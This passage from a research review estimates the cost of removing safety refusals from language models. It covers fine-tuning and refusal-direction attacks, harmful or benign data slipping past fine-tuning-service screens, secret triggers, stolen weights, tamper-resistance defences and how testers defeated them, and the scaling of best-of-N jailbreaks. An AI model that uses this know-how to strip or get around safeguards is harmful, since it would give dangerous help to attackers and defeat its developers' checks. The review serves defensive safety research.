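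The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also treats the safeguards of open-weight models as easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues note that major developers have begun to release models with some resistance to tampering, but that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that fewer than 100 examples were needed to reverse such protections.

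Removing a refusal does not give a model knowledge it never had. Before releasing its open-weight GPT-OSS models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to make them harmful and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), few developers run this kind of test, and nobody has a rigorous way to estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering.

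### Why so little is enough

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. During pretraining, the model learns from ordinary text that an answer opening with "I cannot" is most likely to continue as a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making those opening words likely.

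Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, present several pieces of evidence for this. They tested base models, which have had no safety training, and found that starting each answer with a few words of refusal made them look nearly as safe as safety-trained models. The share of test requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama 2 7B, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma 7B.

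They also compared how likely the base and safety-trained versions of the model were to produce each token in a set of harmful answers. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training does little to stop a model once it has started to comply.

Fine-tuning attacks change the first few tokens of a response the most. When the safety-trained Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The attack is quick because it only has to change the start of the response.

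The paper traces the shortcut to the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers for training don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers that the model writes itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening from which it could be trained to recover.

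More recent training still has this weakness, but it seems avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents the material in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of an answer, the staged version suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total, and the gain persisted well past the opening words.

The other explanation concerns the model's internal activity as it processes text, which at each layer can be written as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list that can be present to varying degrees or absent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in each chat model tested is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made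 them refuse harmless ones.

An attacker who can find and suppress this direction doesn't need to train the model. Volkov expects this to be cheaper than fine-tuning, so the lowest fine-tuning price may overstate the minimum cost of removing a refusal from an open-weight model.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer questions that lack necessary information, and to do things the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were nearly unrelated. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

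However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and only the style of refusal varied. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Their correction helps explain how refusal works, but it gives little reason to think refusals are harder to remove, because suppressing the safety direction was still enough to remove most safety refusals.

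This also helps to explain why a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and others, who found that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate mechanisms. A jailbroken model may still recognise internally that a request is harmful while answering it. If fine-tuning works similarly, it can disable the refusal and leave the model's understanding of the subject intact.

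Both explanations rest mainly on experiments with models that have up to a few tens of billions of weights. They describe what current safety training tends to produce, but don't prove that every trained refusal must be easy to remove.

### The cost of starting from scratch

An attacker who could not remove a model's refusals would have to build or find an equally capable model without them. Feng and colleagues compare their attacks with one way of building such a model, which is to train an existing base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Their attacks used between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours. Published projects that started from a base model used between 500 and 2,560, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many as the longest attack. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the attacks cost $3 to $5.50 and the alternative costs $1,500 to $7,680. The comparison is approximate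 because the projects used different chips.

A refusal can give only limited protection when the developer publishes the base version of a model alongside the finished one. If the finished model's refusals are very expensive to remove, an attacker can train the base version instead. For models of the size in this comparison (7 to 13 billion weights), that would cost a few thousand dollars, so even a perfect safeguard on the finished model could not raise the attacker's cost much above that amount.

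These costs exclude pretraining, by far the largest part of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't have to pay for it. Even if removing such a model's refusals took a thousand times as much computation as Volkov paid for on Llama 3 70B, it would cost $2,500, or one forty-thousandth of a $100 million development budget.

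### Adding access, data and checking

The attacker's full bill has four parts:

total cost = access + data + compute + checking

Zhan and colleagues are unusual in itemising the cost of their data. They estimated $135 for writing the harmful requests, about $45 for generating answers and discarding the useless ones, and $63.18 for training. (OpenAI had not yet published a price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the training estimate assumes 30 times the price for GPT-3.5.) Data therefore made up about three-quarters of the total, at roughly 53 cents per usable example. At that rate, the 5,000 examples behind Volkov's $2.50 attack would have cost about $2,650. An attacker can avoid most of this expense by using fewer examples or an existing dataset, as Feng and colleagues did.

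An attacker who wants instructions that work must also check whether the altered model's answers are right. *Fool's Gold* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to give convincing but wrong answers if someone removed its refusals, then attacked it with reinforcement learning. By the attacker's own measure, the strongest attack did better than it had on an undefended model, but more than half of the answers contained a fatal flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for undefended versions. Someone without expertise in the subject could not have told the difference. How hard it is to check an answer depends on the task. An attacker can test a computer program by running it, but may need a specialist to judge a chemical recipe.

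**Access through a fine-tuning service.** An account may cost little, but the developer can inspect the training data and reject it. In 2023, Qi's team submitted 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's service, which flagged none. OpenAI's separate moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when the researchers asked it to judge them, so a stricter screen was already possible.

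Even a stricter screen fails if it can't detect that the data is harmful. The same team wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, which passed every screen they tried, including GPT-4. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that a thousand harmless samples can also remove refusals. Because ordinary training data can do so much damage to refusals, a company that rejected all data capable of weakening them would have to turn away many honest customers.

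The developer can also test the altered model before letting the customer use it, but this can fail too. Qi's team produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a secret trigger. After Zhan's team reported their attack, OpenAI began filtering some harmful inputs, though the team's training examples still got through.

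Screening can therefore make an attack more expensive even if it can't rule one out. Suppose one submission in five gets through, each attempt needs a new $50 account, and the attacker spends $100 reworking the data after each rejection. On average the attacker needs five accounts ($250) and four rounds of reworking ($400), on top of Zhan's $180 for data and $63 for training. If a specialist charges $200 to check the results, the total is $1,093. The developer can also find and delete the altered model later, and the attacker then has to start again.

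Access to open weights is free, and nobody screens the fine-tuning data. If 100 examples are enough, as they were for Yang's team, the data costs $53 at Zhan's rate. Adding Volkov's price for Llama 3 70B, rounded up to $3, and the same $200 for checking brings the total to $256.

**Access to stolen weights.** The cost of stealing a model's weights depends on the attacker, and Bengio and colleagues describe potential attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. No theft has been confirmed, so any cost estimate is a guess. The table assumes $1 million for the theft. It also assumes $2,500 for computation, because a leading closed model would probably be much larger than Llama 3 70B.

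| Cost | Fine-tuning service | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $250 (assumed) | $0 | $1,000,000 (assumed) |
| Data | $580 ($400 of it assumed) | $53 (at 2023 rates) | $53 (at 2023 rates) |
| Compute | $63 (2023 estimate) | $3 (2024 price) | $2,500 (assumed) |
| Checking | $200 (assumed) | $200 (assumed) | $200 (assumed) |
| Total | $1,093 | $256 | $1,002,753 |

The totals are illustrative, but the differences between the columns don't depend much on the exact figures. When the weights are stolen, gaining access makes up more than 99% of the total cost. Making the refusals ten times as expensive to remove would add less than 3% to that total, so the company's security protects the model far more than its safety training does. An employee who already has access would pay much less.

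With open weights, checking the answers is the largest expense and computation the smallest. Volkov's attack also produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that removes the refusals from any copy of the same model, so later attackers need to pay only to check the answers.

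## Defences meant to make fine-tuning attacks expensive

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop other people from training them further, but can prepare the model before release so that harmful training works badly. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can at best make the attack "sufficiently onerous". The test of such a defence is how much it adds to the resources an attack needs, and most of those that outsiders have tested add very little.

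### Two strategies and four templates

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still competent. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) survey fifteen defences and find that each mainly tries to deny the attacker one of these two things. Some defences, which they call anchoring, aim to stop harmful training from working, so that the model keeps refusing. Others, which they call self-destruction, let the harmful training work but make it ruin the model, so that it will answer any question, but badly.

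Developers build both kinds of defence by giving the model extra training before release. Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at what the trainer wants. Ordinary safety training uses a loss that rises when the model answers harmful requests or answers ordinary requests poorly. Each defence adds something that stands in for a future attack, and Zloczower and colleagues sort these additions into four templates.

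| Template | What the extra training does | Strategy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Keeps refusals in place when the weights or internal activity shift by a limited amount | Anchoring | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Turns the model's internal activity on harmful requests into noise, so that harmful training has little to build on | Anchoring | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | Simulates a short attack and penalises a result the defender doesn't want | Either | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
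| Coupling trap | Ties any improvement at harmful tasks to a loss of general ability | Self-destruction | SEAM, SDD |

The look-ahead template shows how this works:

defence loss = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer intends to release, and L(θ) is the ordinary safety loss, which measures how well the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones. The developer runs a short practice attack on a copy of the model, whose weights become θ′, and calculates a penalty R for how bad the result is for the defender. The developer then adds this penalty to the safety loss, using λ to set how much the practice attack counts, and adjusts the original weights to reduce the total.

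The defence's strategy depends on the penalty R. If R is high when the attacked copy answers harmful requests, the defence is a form of anchoring. CTRAP instead penalises an attacked copy that still works. It trains that copy to produce a fixed error message in ordinary conversation, so that later harmful training should break the model.

SEAM is a coupling trap that needs no practice attack. It trains the model until the weight changes that would make it better at harmful answers oppose those that would make it better at ordinary ones, so progress on one task undoes progress on the other.

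All four templates require the developer to decide in advance how far the weights might move or how long the attack might last, but nothing enforces that limit after release. The attacker sees the finished defence and then chooses how long to train.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed the look-ahead defence Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used it mainly to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama 3 8B, and tested it with multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The unmodified model got 70.5% of the biology questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

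The first stage of TAR turns the model's internal activity on hazardous text into random noise. This lowered the biology score to 27.3% but gave little protection on its own, as fine-tuning attacks raised the average score back to 61.6%.

The second stage runs for 750 rounds. In each round, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks the copy at points along the way. It then adjusts the original model so that the next attack will be less effective. In total, the developer simulates 48,000 steps of attack.

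Tamirisa and colleagues designed the penalty to reward the original model when the attacked copy is uncertain, meaning that it spreads probability evenly over every possible next token. This eventually impeded the simulated attacker along all 64 steps. The more obvious choice, rewarding the original model for making the attacker's loss high, worked less well because the model learned to disrupt only the start of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered.

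The finished model then underwent 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Its biology score after these attacks averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% to 66.0% for models with four other defences. Protection also lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer, so a developer can gain some resistance by using more computation.

The defence also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. A gentler setting kept that score at 62.5%, but the average biology score after an attack was then higher, at 39.9%.

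TAR's protection depended on which attacks the developer simulated during training. One kind of attack raised the biology score to 58.7% on an earlier version. After the researchers added a 64-step example of that attack to the training, the same attack reached only 29.7%. This is encouraging for developers who can anticipate an attack, but attackers may use methods the developer didn't anticipate.

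The version of TAR that protects refusals was much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful test requests succeeded against it, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Its score for conversational quality also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The best evidence for TAR therefore concerns suppressed knowledge, and is little help in working out how to strengthen a commitment to refuse.

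### The same attacks, run again

The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of its attacks, each 1,000 steps long, five times with the training data shuffled differently each time. For all three attacks, the most successful run raised the biology score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

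The published scores fell within the range of these reruns, so they were real but came from runs that happened to favour the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that software had overridden their random settings, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used to train the defence. They describe the protection in their revised paper as consistent for 500 steps and variable by 1,000.

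RepNoise had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reshuffled the data and tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of the three, the most successful of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. Small changes to the training settings made attacks on both defences even more reliable.

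The original TAR paper also reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on a single method and dataset. An average makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers specify exactly which attacks a defence covers, just as safes are rated against specific kinds of attack.

They also found that neither defence had removed the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text its developers had chosen as safe restored most of its score on the weapons-related questions. Training on unrelated material can't teach a model facts it doesn't have, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

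### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest way to get past a defence, training for longer. They applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr 7B). They then fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and compared these 72 runs with 12 runs on the undefended models.

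Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints, or copies of the model at successive points in training, and measured harmfulness and capability at each one. Harmfulness was a judge model's average score, from 0 to 1, for how useful the answers to 1,000 harmful requests would be to the person asking. Capability was the share of correct answers to 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions, averaged over four tests. Plotting both against the amount of training shows how much training it takes to undo each defence and how the model's capability changes along the way.

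Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 defended runs. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

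The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate in which the outcomes differed.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

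The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the developer released. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence, but the attacked model kept most of its capability. The attack on VAA with Qwen3-8B produced a model of little use to the attacker, since it scored about the same as random guessing.

Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. It held at all three learning rates. VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily during harmful training, emphasises them in training, and teaches the model to keep them even when its weights shift slightly. However, VAA cut the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, so few developers would want to release the defended model. The result is also a censored estimate, because it shows only that this attack needs more than 3,375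 steps.

The curves are good evidence that these six defences wear off, but weaker evidence of exactly when. The experiment used one dataset, one training objective and one random seed per run. More seeds would probably make the defences look worse, since an attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result. The experiment didn't test TAR, SEAM or any defence that relies on information removal. The researchers also used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, so those scores aren't fully independent. Each run followed a schedule planned for the full 3,375 steps, so the early checkpoints don't show the fewest steps an attacker would need.

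### Searching for a better attack

A real attacker can also try many settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with 40 tries at finding good settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost most of their knowledge.

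All 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Part of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

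The same team also built seven defences from scratch on three models. Four left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them easy to turn harmful.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples. It could also help on a fine-tuning service, where the developer can limit how long training runs.

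The inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last for several hundred. Hossain and colleagues cite the review by Casper and colleagues for this comparison.

Other attacks involve no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM or TAR, then attacked them by suppressing the internal direction associated with refusal. The table shows the share of requests from one benchmark that got harmful answers.

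| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded on it, but trying only ten well-chosen variants gave about 85% of the full effect on average. TAR did noticeably better than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, so TAR's result may not apply exactly to the published version.

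SEAM was designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, so an attack that doesn't use fine-tuning doesn't trigger it. Attack cost is the cost of the cheapest known attack, so a defence that makes only one attack more expensive may barely change it. Kuo and colleagues added the attack without fine-tuning to the defences' training, which cut its success rates by 10% to 20%.

### From steps to dollars

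Resistance to thousands of steps sounds impressive, but a step is just one update to the weights. Its price depends on the size of the model and on how much text the update covers. As with running a model, each token takes about 2N operations to process in a model with N weights, and working out the update takes roughly twice as many again. So:

operations = steps × examples per step × tokens per example × 6N

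The table applies this to a model with eight billion weights. It assumes 512 tokens per example (the maximum in the experiment by Zloczower and colleagues), a chip that sustains 300 trillion operations per second, and a price of $3 per GPU-hour. Two of the rows use 64 examples per step, as in the larger attacks that Qi and colleagues reran.

| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Time on one chip | Cost |
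|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run by Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 37 minutes | $1.84 |
| Length TAR resists consistently | 500 | 64 | 44 minutes | $2.18 |
| Length TAR's developers first reported | 5,000 | 64 | 7.3 hours | $21.85 |

These estimates could be off by a factor of a few, but a large error would hardly change the conclusion. Even if TAR had withstood 5,000 steps, an attacker could have run that many for about $22, and in less than an hour with eight chips. Volkov spent under 50 cents to remove the refusals from an undefended model of this size, so the defence would have raised the price more than fortyfold, but almost anyone could still pay it.

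Failed attempts add to the cost. If the attacker needs 40 tries to find settings that work, as in *TamperBench*, the total is about $87 for 500-step attacks and $874 for 5,000-step attacks. This search is probably a bigger obstacle than the length of any single run, especially for someone who doesn't know which settings to vary. But the first attacker to succeed can publish the settings or the altered model.

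A defence on this model would have to withstand about 2.3 million training steps to raise the cost of a single run to $10,000. If the developer has published the base version, training that instead would become cheaper long before then.

Each fine-tuning step also takes more compute when more weights are in use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so those who misuse them in this way are likely to be mainly well-resourced attackers. This obstacle comes from the model's size and would exist without any defence.

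### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

TAR and RepNoise are meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes building tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models by filtering their pretraining text. According to Casper and colleagues, the multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

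When a model's training data has been filtered, an attacker who removes its refusals must still find text containing the missing knowledge, prepare it and train the model on it. Filtering doesn't make the refusals themselves harder to remove, but it makes the attack depend more on data and expertise, which are harder to rent than computing power. Someone who has collected and understood the right documents may also have less use for the model.

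Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but also one in which it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because developers often don't publish how much they filtered. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows how well it could work in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

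Filtering is also risky for the developer, who may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive training run and then have to start again. Larger models might need stricter filters if they can learn a subject from fewer documents. Filtering cannot protect models that developers have already trained.

### Planting wrong answers

The false answers in *Fool's Gold* appear only after an attacker removes the model's refusals. During training, the developer simulates this removal and teaches the altered model to get a critical element wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature. Other parts of the training keep the released model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

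An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can learn to behave differently before and after an attack. Qwen3-14B was trained, using the same simulated removal, to produce the phrase in response to certain prompts. The released model produced it in 0.55% of its answers, and the attacked model in 99.98%. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of answers before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

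The paper then applied the defence to eight models from five families. An AI judge looked for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. For the seven models that met the paper's targets, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests after the attack had such a flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20%, against a target of 40%.

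An attacker can respond by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. If the true value recurs while the false ones vary, taking the most common value for each element will find it. The last column of the table shows how often this method, applied to 64 answers, recovered a fully correct procedure in a test on 24 prompts per model.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers, undefended | Fatally flawed answers, defended | Procedure recovered by voting |
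|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

On Qwen3.5-27B, the defence makes a single answer unreliable but doesn't stop an attacker willing to ask 64 times. On Qwen3-14B, the false values often agree with one another, so the vote can be misleading. In a larger, 74-prompt test on that model, an attacker who accepted only clear-cut votes accepted 15 procedures, ten of which contained a critical error.

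An attacker does considerably better if they can test whether a proposed value is right, even if they can't supply the right one themselves. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker who could check half of the critical elements recovered a complete procedure for 16.1% of prompts, and one who could check all of them did so for 41.7%. Even the attacker who could check everything often failed, because for a fifth of the elements, none of the 64 answers contained the correct value.

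The defence therefore raises the cost of checking answers, which was already the attacker's largest expense for an open-weight model. Suppose again that a specialist charges $200 to check an answer. If one answer in ten is free of fatal flaws, the attacker should expect to pay roughly $2,000 to check about ten answers and find a good one. The same calculation gives about $250 for the undefended Qwen3-14B. The attacker pays only once to remove the refusals but has to pay for checking with every new question. The real cost could be lower if voting narrows the candidates, or higher if an answer without a fatal flaw still has smaller errors.

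An attacker with another source of information can avoid much of this effort. When the researcher fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on 100 unchecked answers from a different model that doesn't refuse, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83.4% to 29.5%. The defence also fails if the developer has already published an undefended version of the same model. It has no effect on jailbreaks, because they never put the model into the state that triggers the false answers.

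Planting wrong answers can also harm people other than the attacker. Someone who innocently downloads a modified copy of the model may unknowingly get confident falsehoods, and a wrong procedure can be more dangerous than the right one. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

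## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can only send prompts often has to try many times, and He and colleagues found that some attacks keep succeeding on more requests well past the tenth attempt. Testers can usually run tens or hundreds of attempts per request, while an attacker can automate thousands. Using the smaller test to predict the success rate over thousands of attempts requires assumptions about how the attempts relate to each other and how much the requests differ.

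### Equal and independent attempts

Suppose an attacker makes repeated varied attempts at one request, and each has the same chance p of getting the forbidden answer, whatever happened before. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 therefore offers little protection against someone willing to try 500 times. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts, so a safeguard that divides p by ten means an attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

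A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, then after 100 attempts 63% of requests will count as broken. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, and a stricter judge counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Repeated attempts therefore require a more accurate judge than a single attempt does.

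### Requests that differ in difficulty

Some requests are much easier to break than others. Suppose p is 0.1 for half of the requests in a test and 0.0001 for the other half.

| Attempts per request | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | All requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

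A tester who put the average success rate of 5% into the formula would predict 99% success after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50%. The doubling rule that Carlini and colleagues recommend also fails here. Going from 100 attempts to 200 raises success only from 50% to 51%, which makes the curve look flat. Yet most of the hard requests will succeed within 10,000 attempts.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the average block rate was misleading. The study tested two defences for the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each. One defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other stopped 95.6%. If all requests had been equally difficult, the attacker would have succeeded at least once on about 18 requests under the first defence and 99 under the second. The actual numbers were 12 and 10. The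 second defence probably failed repeatedly on the same few requests, which lowered its average but gave an attacker little help with the others.

### Where the power law comes from

With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts often falls as a power law, in proportion to n<sup>−b</sup> for some fixed b. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share roughly in half. The chance that any single request stays unbroken falls far faster, because it shrinks by the same factor with every attempt.

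*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the hardest requests. After n attempts, most requests with a success chance per attempt well above 1/n have broken and most with a chance well below 1/n have not, so the unbroken share is close to the share with a chance below 1/n. If the share of requests with a chance below p is about Cp<sup>b</sup> for small p, where C and b are constants, then the unbroken share is roughly C(1/n)<sup>b</sup>, a power law in n.

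The exact calculation averages (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> over all requests. For small p this is close to e<sup>−np</sup>, and the density of requests at p is the slope of Cp<sup>b</sup>, which is Cbp<sup>b−1</sup>. So:

unbroken share ≈ ∫ e<sup>−np</sup> × Cbp<sup>b−1</sup> dp

Substituting z = np moves n outside the integral:

unbroken share ≈ n<sup>−b</sup> × Cb ∫ z<sup>b−1</sup>e<sup>−z</sup> dz

The remaining integral doesn't depend on n, so it only changes the constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the curve follows a power law only if the difficulties are distributed this way near zero.

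The theory was checked against published tests by Hughes and others, who made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. Individual requests followed the simple formula, while the averages for most models followed a power law. The power law was fitted to the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken when the success rate is high. The table shows the success rates calculated from the fits for five models.

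| Model | Fitted b | Success after 100 attempts | Success after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 14% | 55% |

Llama 3 8B was the exception. The success rate rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

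The value of b for a commitment depends on the requests used to test it as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people who build benchmarks choose questions of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that extrapolating a power law from early results works badly and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. This method plots the early results on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, and extends the line. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and some points are much noisier than others. A few very hard requests may also have almost no effect on the early curve but largely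 determine its later shape. The researchers instead estimate the distribution of difficulty directly and use more of the test attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often.

Another method puts each request's observed success rate into the simple formula, which gives p = 0 to any request that never broke in 100 attempts, as if it were unbreakable. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by fitting a smooth distribution of difficulty to all the requests together. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats unbroken requests as unbreakable.

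The same approach can estimate how many attempts it takes to break 95% of requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These predictions extend only slightly beyond the tested range. Over a longer range, a small error in b becomes a large error in the predicted number of attempts. Suppose 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the attacker wants to reduce that to 5%. The unbroken share has to fall by a factor of four, which takes 100 × 4<sup>1/b</sup> attempts in total. That is 3,200 attempts if b is 0.4, but about 10,200 if b is 0.3.

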